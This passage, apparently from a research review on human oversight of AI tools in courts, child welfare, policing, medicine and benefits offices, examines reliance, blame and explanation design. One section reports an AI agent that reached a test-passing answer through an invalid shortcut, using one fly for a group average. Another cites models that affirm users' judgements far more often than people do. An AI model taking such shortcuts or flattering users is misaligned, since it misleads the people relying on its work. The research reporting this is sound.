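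| Dutch police | 31 months of fieldwork | Replaced predictions with their own judgement |

### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compares courts with newsrooms. Stanford News (2017) reports that Christin found people in both using algorithms differently from how they were intended to be used. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Sarah Brayne and Christin) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Police officers and legal professionals there feared that managers would use the prediction tools to monitor them and narrow their discretion. Some put off using the tools, and others tampered with the data to make it useless. Resistance was strongest where a tool also helped managers keep track of staff.

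According to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), Pennsylvania's judges ignored the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped the tool from showing judges the score. If a defendant's risk is low or high, the judge's form displays "Additional Information", which means that the judge should consider ordering a background report. Otherwise it displays "NA".

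Only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at the tool's output, and neither could recall a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Several called the tool useless, and several didn't know where on the form to find it. One judge, who didn't believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The judges already had settled habits about ordering reports. A report could also take 60 days or more, which some defendants would spend in jail.

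Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this, because some judges who ignored the tool were enthusiastic about other risk assessments. The evidence of non-use is good. Although it rests on what judges said, the commission's figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports, and the judges who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in the tool than most.

Pruss also sees the case as a reason to abandon such instruments altogether, since they are expensive and have shown no benefit in practice. That argument is persuasive for this tool but weaker for risk scores in general, because judges never saw most of the information this one produced. For the same reason, ignoring a recommendation they never noticed shouldn't be counted as resisting it.

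### What child-protection workers knew and what they assumed

The Allegheny hotline workers looked at their scores, and they often knew things that the tool left out. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched them take calls and asked them to think aloud as they decided. One worker described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the record of a jailed father who had no contact with the child. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which could push the score up. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child, so the workers sent an investigator. These observations support De-Arteaga and colleagues' guess that workers caught faulty scores by comparing them with this kind of information.

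In Douglas County, teams discussed each report and reached a view before they opened the score, which ran from 1 to 20. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that when the score matched their view, teams said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its view. When the score didn't match, teams explained why the tool must be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old history or a parent's drinking, or couldn't know that the family was already seeing a social worker. They got little from scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

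Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both cases the team had decided against a new investigation, then reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Eiermann and colleagues found no principled objection to the tool and no significant association between scores and decisions. But the sample was small, and by a rough calculation from their figures, the odds of an investigation could still have been up to 80% higher for a report that scored ten points more than another.

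They read the missing association as confirming that scores seldom changed anyone's mind. It may also reflect that the teams and the tool were judging different things. If they had been judging the same thing, high-scoring reports would have led to more investigations even if nobody had looked at the scores. But the score predicted whether a child would go into care within two years, while the teams were deciding whether the latest allegation deserved an investigation, so a team could reasonably close a report that scored 19. The teams' one-sided scrutiny is harder to defend, because a team that questions only the scores it dislikes will rarely discover its own mistakes.

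Workers in both counties also held false beliefs about what went into the score. Allegheny workers thought that a report's score rose with the number of people it named. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but additional children lowered it. Douglas County teams expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, but the tool didn't use those records, so a worker who adjusted for their effect would be correcting an error that didn't exist.

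The Allegheny workers had little chance to learn how the model worked. The tool's designers and administrators deliberately told them little about it so that they couldn't adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The workers placed informal bets on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with a relative left out to see what changed. One supervisor watched a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Keeping the model secret may have prevented some manipulation, but it also left staff guessing when to override a score.

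### Colleagues between the tool and the decision

The person who acts on a prediction may never see the original output. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows a group of Dutch intelligence officers whose job was to pass on an algorithm's predictions of where and when crime would occur. At first they just listed the predictions for police managers, who had little use for them. The officers then tried to learn how the algorithm worked and what the police needed. They came to know police work well but never understood the algorithm, and they eventually replaced its predictions with their own judgement.

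We don't know whether the intelligence officers' judgement was better than the algorithm's. But anyone who measured how far the managers relied on the algorithm would have been measuring how far they relied on the officers. The same could happen in a benefits office where a team leader sorts the fraud scores each morning and gives caseworkers the ones that look plausible. A study that observed only the caseworkers would miss the most important decision, which is the team leader's choice of which scores to pass on.

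Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses monitored the alerts, checked the patient's records and phoned the emergency physician. They had to work out how to raise the matter with a busy doctor who ranked above them and hadn't asked for advice. Elish and Watkins argue that the tool succeeded largely because of this effort, which few people noticed.

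An intermediary doesn't necessarily filter out errors, though. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police's trials of live facial recognition, in which software compared passers-by with a watchlist. Police staff looked at each match and decided whether it was credible enough to stop the person. Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, staff accepted 26. Officers lost four of these people in the crowd and checked the identities of the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Nobody checked the 16 people whose matches staff had rejected. Even if all 16 of those matches were false, staff caught only about half of the false matches (16 of 30).

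### Who takes the blame

Some Allegheny workers followed scores they believed were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores. Workers didn't know whether there was an acceptable rate, but they felt they had exceeded it in some months. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overriding a high score also required a written explanation. The designers had meant this to encourage reflection and collect feedback, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Several said that replies from the administration only explained why the score was right. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had, partly because they had given up on improving it.

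Following the score also caused problems. Caseworkers sometimes complained to a supervisor about investigations that seemed unnecessary. The supervisor found the decision to investigate hard to explain, because caseworkers couldn't see the score that had led to it.

Elish calls a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply the idea to people who supervise AI agents, and warn that organisations often make these people responsible for failures without giving them the authority or resources to prevent any.

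A recommendation can also protect people from blame. Albright argues that it did so for Kentucky's bail judges, but those judges could point to a policy that the legislature had approved. A caseworker may not have that protection, because the office can say that the score was only advice and that the caseworker made the decision. If staff expect blame for a bad override but not for following a bad score, they will tend to follow the score, and may learn only after a failure that they were responsible for following it.

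Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends less on how a reviewer interacts with an AI system than on the relationships that the professionals who use it have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, professionals develop expertise by working and arguing with others, so a tool that isolates them will make them worse at overseeing it.

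The Allegheny fieldwork supports much of this. Workers in an open office asked each other about puzzling scores and got facts the tool lacked from phone calls with people connected to a case. Their poor relationship with the people who maintained the tool discouraged them from reporting possible errors. But relationships can also increase over-reliance, as pressure from the analytics team did.

Banks's prediction that AI will make professionals consult each other less has weaker support. Banks cites a finding that leading language models affirmed people's judgements 49% more often than other people did, and that people preferred the models that affirmed them. A chatbot that always agrees might well replace a critical colleague. But a risk score doesn't always match the professional's judgement, and in both child-protection agencies surprising scores prompted discussion between colleagues.

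### AI agents that get the right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh's own fieldwork took place in a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab calculates each fly's average speed, then averages across the group. An agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the lab's test counted it as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

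The usual measures of reliance handle this poorly. An experiment that scored only final answers would count the output as correct and anyone who accepted it as relying on the AI appropriately. With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

Checking the method can take far more work than checking the answer. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about US presidents' birthplaces. For another task, classifying leg movements, the lab's lead researcher had a quicker check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line on the plot should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can still look plausible if the agent shifts the labels by one video frame when it moves data between programs.

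These researchers evaluated agents for a living, so they had the time and a reason to check how the agents got their results. Their experience shows that an agent can get a correct result by a bad method, but not how often someone who only wanted the result would miss the problem.

### Why fieldwork finds resistance and laboratories find deference

The contrast between experiments and fieldwork is real but less sharp than it first appears. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight, while US immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Fieldworkers also learn most from cases in which staff disagree with the tool and explain why. The Douglas County teams had little to say about scores that matched their own view. When a reviewer quietly accepts a wrong score, a fieldworker has almost nothing to record.

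*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on people working with AI consists of isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. It argues that researchers need ethnography to understand the effects of organisational pressure, limited time and scarce resources. That is a good reason to do fieldwork, but it doesn't explain why fieldwork finds more resistance, because in Allegheny organisational pressure made people follow the tool more.

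Perhaps professionals resist because real cases matter more to them than made-up ones. High stakes alone can't explain the resistance, since the immigration officers were deciding whether to lock people up. Professionals' freedom to disagree seems more important. Pennsylvania judges could ignore their tool without penalty, and the Douglas County training told caseworkers that a score did not require any particular action. Allegheny workers had to go through an override process for the highest scores, and researchers found both resistance and reluctant compliance among them.

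Weak tools explain some of the resistance. Experimenters often tell participants that the AI is highly accurate, as Schlicker and colleagues told physicians before the AI began to fail. In Douglas County, by contrast, even children with the maximum score of 20 had only a 35% chance of going into care within two years, so a caseworker who treated that score as a firm prediction would have been wrong about two times in three. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored the state's tool but liked a more detailed one were also responding to the quality of the information. But the radiologists at Urbanside dismissed results from tools with high published accuracy, so a better tool wouldn't necessarily end the resistance.

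Staff may also lose trust in a tool after seeing it make mistakes, which participants in a short experiment have little chance to do, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The Douglas County researchers began collecting data soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had seen few of its errors. In Allegheny, where the tool had been in use for about five years, workers thought they disagreed with it less than before.

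The choice of sites may exaggerate the contrast, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers are drawn to controversial tools, so they are less likely to study one that staff follow without complaint. Few public agencies let researchers in, and Pruss, who discloses taking part in activism against technology used for imprisonment, recruited only 17% of the judges approached. The Douglas County teams knew that researchers were recording them and may have wanted to show that they could think for themselves.

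The explanation that best fits the evidence is that some people had more information beyond the AI's output than others. Kawakami and colleagues note that in much of the earlier research, the AI had all the relevant information the person had, and sometimes more. The hotline worker has spoken to the caller, so disagreeing with the score can be sensible even if the tool is good. The London police staff had little to go on besides a camera image and a watchlist photograph, and they accepted most of the matches.

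An agency could test this by planting errors in copies of closed cases and giving only half of its reviewers the notes from the original phone calls. If reviewers resist scores mainly because they know things the scores leave out, those with the notes should reject more of the wrong scores without rejecting more of the right ones. If they reject more of both, the notes have only made them more confident.

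## Deciding whether to show explanations

Allegheny's hotline workers and Urbanside's breast radiologists often had to guess why a tool had produced a particular output. Both groups might have done better with an explanation, meaning any information that appears with an output about how the system reached it or why it should be right. In a benefits office, an explanation of a high fraud score could take several forms:

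| Kind | What the caseworker would see |
|---|---|
| Influential inputs | A ranked list of factors, with "unexplained deposit" at the top |
| Highlighted region | A box or heatmap over part of a scanned payslip |
| Similar cases | Three past claims like this one, with their outcomes |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing that the claimant has undeclared income |
| Sources | Links to the bank statement and the insurer's letter |

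The links would let the caseworker verify the score, since one click opens the letter showing that the deposit was an insurance payout. The paragraph might only make the wrong score more persuasive. The ranked list could accurately describe how the model works without helping the caseworker tell whether the deposit was income.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

Many early experiments found that people decided more accurately when they saw explanations of the AI's outputs. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their accuracy. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%.

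Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether beer and book reviews were favourable, and answering law-school admission questions. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the admission questions.

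On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews didn't show this pattern, perhaps because most people could already see the AI's mistakes there. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis showed that on the law questions, people mainly had trouble telling which answers were wrong. Explanations didn't help with that because they made every answer more convincing.

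Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on the 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell when they saw biased predictions. Each clinician read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, according to The Hospitalist. Clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI and got 73% of those diagnoses right. For six other cases they saw a model's predictions, half of which came from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

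With the sound model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the image explanations and 4.4 with them. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without them and 9.1 with them. The estimated benefit of explaining the biased predictions was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have had no effect, but they could also have recovered more than half of the 11.3-point loss.

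Jabbour and colleagues meant the flaws to be obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some images showed the model relying on low bone density, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis. But a clinician who notices this learns only that the model relied on the wrong feature. They still have to read the lungs themselves, and the clinicians in this study were general hospital clinicians, not radiologists.

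Adding image explanations to AI predictions did not significantly improve neurosurgeons' accuracy in an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates among the most reliable. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with AI predictions (87.7%), then with highlighted regions as well (88.5%). In another experiment the review describes, 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. They rated these higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't show that the explanations would improve decisions.

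### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to check an AI's answer. They check when the expected gain exceeds the effort. In terms of time, checking pays if:

chance that the AI is wrong × share of errors a check catches × cost of an error > cost of a check

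Suppose the fraud score is wrong in 5% of cases, an error costs the caseworker 20 minutes of later repair, and a check catches every error. The expected saving is 0.05 × 1 × 20 = 1 minute, so checking pays only if it takes less than a minute. Here is how some invented explanations would compare:

| What the caseworker sees | Time to check | Errors caught | Expected saving | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
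| Score only | 6 minutes | 100% | 60 seconds | No |
| Score and a summary of the file | 3 minutes | 100% | 60 seconds | No |
| Score and links to the deposit and the letter | 40 seconds | 100% | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Score and a list of influential inputs | 40 seconds | 50% | 30 seconds | No |

The summary halves the work of checking, but it shouldn't change what a caseworker who is trying to save time does. This may be why so many experiments find no benefit from explanations that look useful.

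Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. On large mazes, where solving the maze was laborious but following a line was easy, the path reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce it, presumably because following them took too much effort. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

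In a small exploratory study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. That shows people will reject an answer they know to be wrong, but a real tool that could mark its own mistakes in blue could correct them instead. Even the ordinary paths were unusually helpful, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The experiments are good evidence that making answers easy to check reduces over-reliance, but much weaker evidence that an office's tool can do this.

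The calculation also depends on who bears the consequences of an error. If the office valued the harm to a claimant who wrongly loses benefits at ten hours of staff time, a check of up to 30 minutes would be worthwhile. A caseworker with a daily quota may count only their own 20 minutes, or nothing if someone else does the repairs. They would then skip checks that the office would want them to make, and a better explanation might not change this.

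### What a reviewer can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a stricter claim: an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation made verification possible. It did so in five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, explanations never demonstrably produced that result. (The pair did beat both in three of them, but it also did so without explanations.)

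The pattern is striking, though Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and knew the results. The five successes also all involved tasks with definite answers, namely mazes, trivia and questions about texts.

Explanations are persuasive in themselves, and an AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might call a film review favourable and highlight the opening praise for the special effects, although the reviewer concludes that the film is terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a person who notices the flaw may reject the answer. Even if they avoid that mistake, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

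Risk scores are especially hard to verify. A caseworker can establish whether a payslip is forged, but a hotline worker cannot verify from a file that a child will go into care within two years. The hotline worker can verify only what went into the score. In Allegheny, displaying the input values might still have exposed the glitch that distorted some scores.

### Evidence for and against each option

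Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. Seeing the path to the AI's preferred exit hardly helps, because another exit might be closer. Seeing the paths to all three would settle the question. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a similar approach to decisions in general. The system would present evidence for and against each option and leave the person to decide, instead of recommending one option and justifying it.

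One way to do this is to use the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio introduced earlier. Suppose an unexplained deposit is three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, and a genuine insurer's letter is ten times as common in honest claims. The deposit has a weight of log 3 ≈ +1.1 towards fraud, and the letter has a weight of log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. If the two are independent, their weights add up to −1.2, which favours honesty. The caseworker sees both numbers and can object to either, for example because the letter looks altered.

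In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in experiments. People using it decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or an explanation alone, but they under-relied slightly more than those who got a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both answers but kept the AI's recommendation, and accuracy didn't improve. Removing the recommendation may therefore matter more than adding the counter-evidence, though no single experiment has compared the two changes. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale, which could include a benefits office with several hundred claims a day.

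### Written reasons and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what those reasons do to people's judgement. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answer, and varied whether the answer was right, whether reasons followed it, and whether it came with three links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI:

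| | Answer only | With reasons | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people were more likely to accept an AI's answer when it came with reasons, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong without help.

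The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their average accuracy would be about 65% with the answer only, 75% with reasons, 71% with sources and 77% with both. An office that wanted the highest average accuracy would show both, but one that employed reviewers mainly to catch errors would do better with sources alone. Persuasive reasons can correct under-reliance on a good tool, but they do it by making the reviewer less useful as a check.

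Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. But the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong. If a tool invents its sources or picks only those that support its mistake, people who never open them can't tell.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

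Many newer models also display their reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that seeing this reasoning made people trust the AI more and rely less on knowledge that only they had. This is a serious drawback in an office where caseworkers know things that the system doesn't. However, for the longer version of the reasoning in this study, the researchers had the model's original text condensed into three reasons in favour of the decision, in the style of someone thinking aloud. A display that included any doubts from the original text might have had a different effect.

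### Matching the explanation to the task

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found little support for explanations as a general remedy for automation bias. Explanations often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study, 41 clinicians screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation, and none significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations. The review left out conference papers, including the experiments by Bansal and Kim and their colleagues, but those experiments wouldn't have changed its conclusion about written reasons.

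Romeo and Conti also found that explanations can be too complex or too simple. In a study of hiring, complex explanations added to people's mental load. Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants were most vulnerable to wrong advice when its explanation contained little information. The cost-benefit account can reconcile these results, since a long explanation takes too much effort to check and a very short one may leave out what the reader needs to check it.

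| Task | What to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that documents can answer | Accurate sources, at the relevant passage if possible | Kim and colleagues found fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check | The full solution, in a form people can follow quickly | Good for large mazes, untested in most offices |
| Medical images | A mark on a finding that a specialist can examine | Only fieldwork at Urbanside; heatmaps have shown no clear benefit |
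| Predictions about people | The input values, so that staff can correct them | Lists of influential inputs have not improved decisions; showing values for correction is untested |
| Choices between a few options | Evidence for and against each | Promising, from Le and colleagues |

The table omits explanations that use similar cases because the evidence for them is mixed. In the experiment on explanation style described earlier, examples reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance.

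### Testing an explanation

To test an explanation, an office can have caseworkers judge closed claims, some with correct AI scores and some with planted errors, and randomly choose which claims of each kind come with the explanation. Suppose that without it, caseworkers follow 80% of correct scores and 40% of wrong ones. If those figures rise to 90% and 50% with the explanation, it has only made the scores more persuasive. If they become 85% and 20%, it has helped caseworkers tell correct scores from wrong ones. A test that used only correct scores would favour an explanation with the first result over one with the second.

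The comparison group should see the same scores without an explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) included such a group alongside others that saw a model's full reasoning or a summary of it. Ideally, another group would see a placebo explanation, such as "This score reflects several factors in the claimant's record". The study of psychiatrists used its own version of such a placebo. If the placebo raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Studies of written reasons should also vary how confident the reasons sound separately from whether they are correct, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did.

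Planted errors need to be shown with the explanations the tool would produce for them. If researchers write these explanations by hand, they may make the flaws too easy to find, as in the mazes, or too hard. They can avoid this problem by running the tool on altered copies of old files.

Fok and Weld object to using outcomes at all to judge whether reliance was appropriate. If two identical loan applicants get the same advice and only one defaults, a lender who followed the advice both times would count as relying on it appropriately in only one case. The objection is strong for predictions, where the office should judge an explanation by average results over many cases, but weak when the file already contained the right answer.

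Finally, researchers should record how long caseworkers spend on each claim. If the explanation halves the number of wrong scores that caseworkers follow but adds two minutes to every claim, an office with 300 claims a day would need ten more hours of staff time each day. The office might catch more errors by spending those hours on full reviews of a random sample of claims.

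## Choosing and testing other changes to the oversight interface

An office can also change when reviewers see an output, how the screen presents it, and what they hear about the system beforehand. Any of these changes can reduce over-reliance by making reviewers follow the AI less overall, in which case they also reject more of its correct answers.

Suppose a caseworker follows all 100 of a system's outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. After a change to the screen, the caseworker rejects four of the wrong outputs but also nine of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A study that counted only wrong outputs would report a 40% fall in over-reliance and miss the drop in accuracy.

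Change in accuracy = error rate × share of wrong outputs rescued − (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs lost

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the change in accuracy is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.05, a drop of five points. If people behaved the same way in an experiment where the AI was wrong 30% of the time, accuracy would rise by five points. The break-even error rate is 20%. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make a change look helpful when it would do harm at work.

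Whether to make the change also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Catching four more wrong outputs outweighs rejecting nine more right ones if following a wrong output does more than 2.25 times (9 ÷ 4) as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of recommendations to stop someone's benefits, since following a wrong one may leave a family without income. With recommendations to approve a claim, following a wrong one means paying a claim that the office should have refused, and rejecting a right one leaves an honest claimant waiting. If the office considers those about equally bad, it shouldn't make the change. A reliable second review of every rejected output would strengthen the case for the change, because rejecting a right output would then only take up staff time.

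### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to break the habit of accepting advice without examining it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. They tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

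| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 0.36 standard deviations and raised correct answers on the AI's errors by 0.66. People were still far less accurate on those questions than people with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the results give no evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer works better than a short delay.

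Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. That fall could be chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The group averages only weakly support this. People in the forcing conditions rated the system as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they were not significantly less willing to trust or use it. The evidence is mainly correlational, in that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This may be because people dislike having to think, or just because those who trust an AI accept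 more of its wrong answers.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work (a trait called need for cognition), it raised the share who got both ingredients right despite a wrong suggestion from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant increase. But both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at picking the ingredient to remove, so an office shouldn't assume that forcing helps only staff who enjoy demanding mental work.

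### Why answering first sometimes makes no difference

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered before consulting the AI. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

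This trial differed from the meal experiment in ways that could explain the result. The AI alone averaged 87% and physicians without it averaged 75%, so deferring to the AI usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, and the overall score doesn't measure whether answering first helped physicians catch the few mistakes the AI made. When physicians answered first, the AI also read their answer before giving its own, and it often repeated their diagnoses. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% when the AI did.

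Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) better isolate the effect of order in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They randomly assigned 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. Everyone answered twice so that the two orders took similar effort. When the AI was wrong, both the public and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when a written explanation came first.

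Answering first doesn't always help, even when the AI makes many mistakes. The physicians classifying heart sounds did no better by answering first, although the AI was wrong half the time. Forming an opinion evidently doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), all 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before seeing an AI's answer and its sources. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases. In 15 of those 17, they had judged that a source supported the AI's answer. No group saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how many more correct answers the physicians would have lost if they hadn't answered first.

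Those losses have to be weighed against the gains. Across 736 decisions, the AI's answers led physicians to correct 110 mistakes and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. Making physicians more resistant to the AI could easily have prevented more than 23 of those corrections.

Answering first may also make people too attached to their answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation. This helps only if confident people are usually right. Answering first also takes time. Everett and colleagues' answer-first group spent 92 seconds longer per case than the other group, once the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the procedure.

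The most likely way for cognitive forcing to fail in an office is that caseworkers type any answer just to see the score. The office can check for this by comparing their first answers with the decisions of colleagues who work without a score. If the first answers are much less accurate, the caseworkers are probably guessing.

### Offering options instead of one recommendation

Another way to make people reason for themselves is to avoid giving them a single recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In the study, 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in difficult written cases. An expert panel had rated every possible choice.

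| Advice shown | Best treatments chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendation was often poor. No group differed significantly from physicians without advice. Physicians who saw a weak recommendation tended to adjust it to a similar treatment, and these adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans less similar to the recommendation. But they also chose the exact recommendation more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad, so they still over-relied on it.

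This result counts against assuming that less directive advice is safer. It needn't apply to an office where caseworkers either open an investigation or close the file, because they can't slightly adjust a yes-or-no recommendation. Le and colleagues got more encouraging results by showing people evidence for and against each option, which gives them more to reason with than a list of treatments to avoid.

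### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display shows reviewers which outputs deserve attention. It is useful only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. An office can test this by grouping past outputs by confidence level and checking what share of each group turned out to be right.

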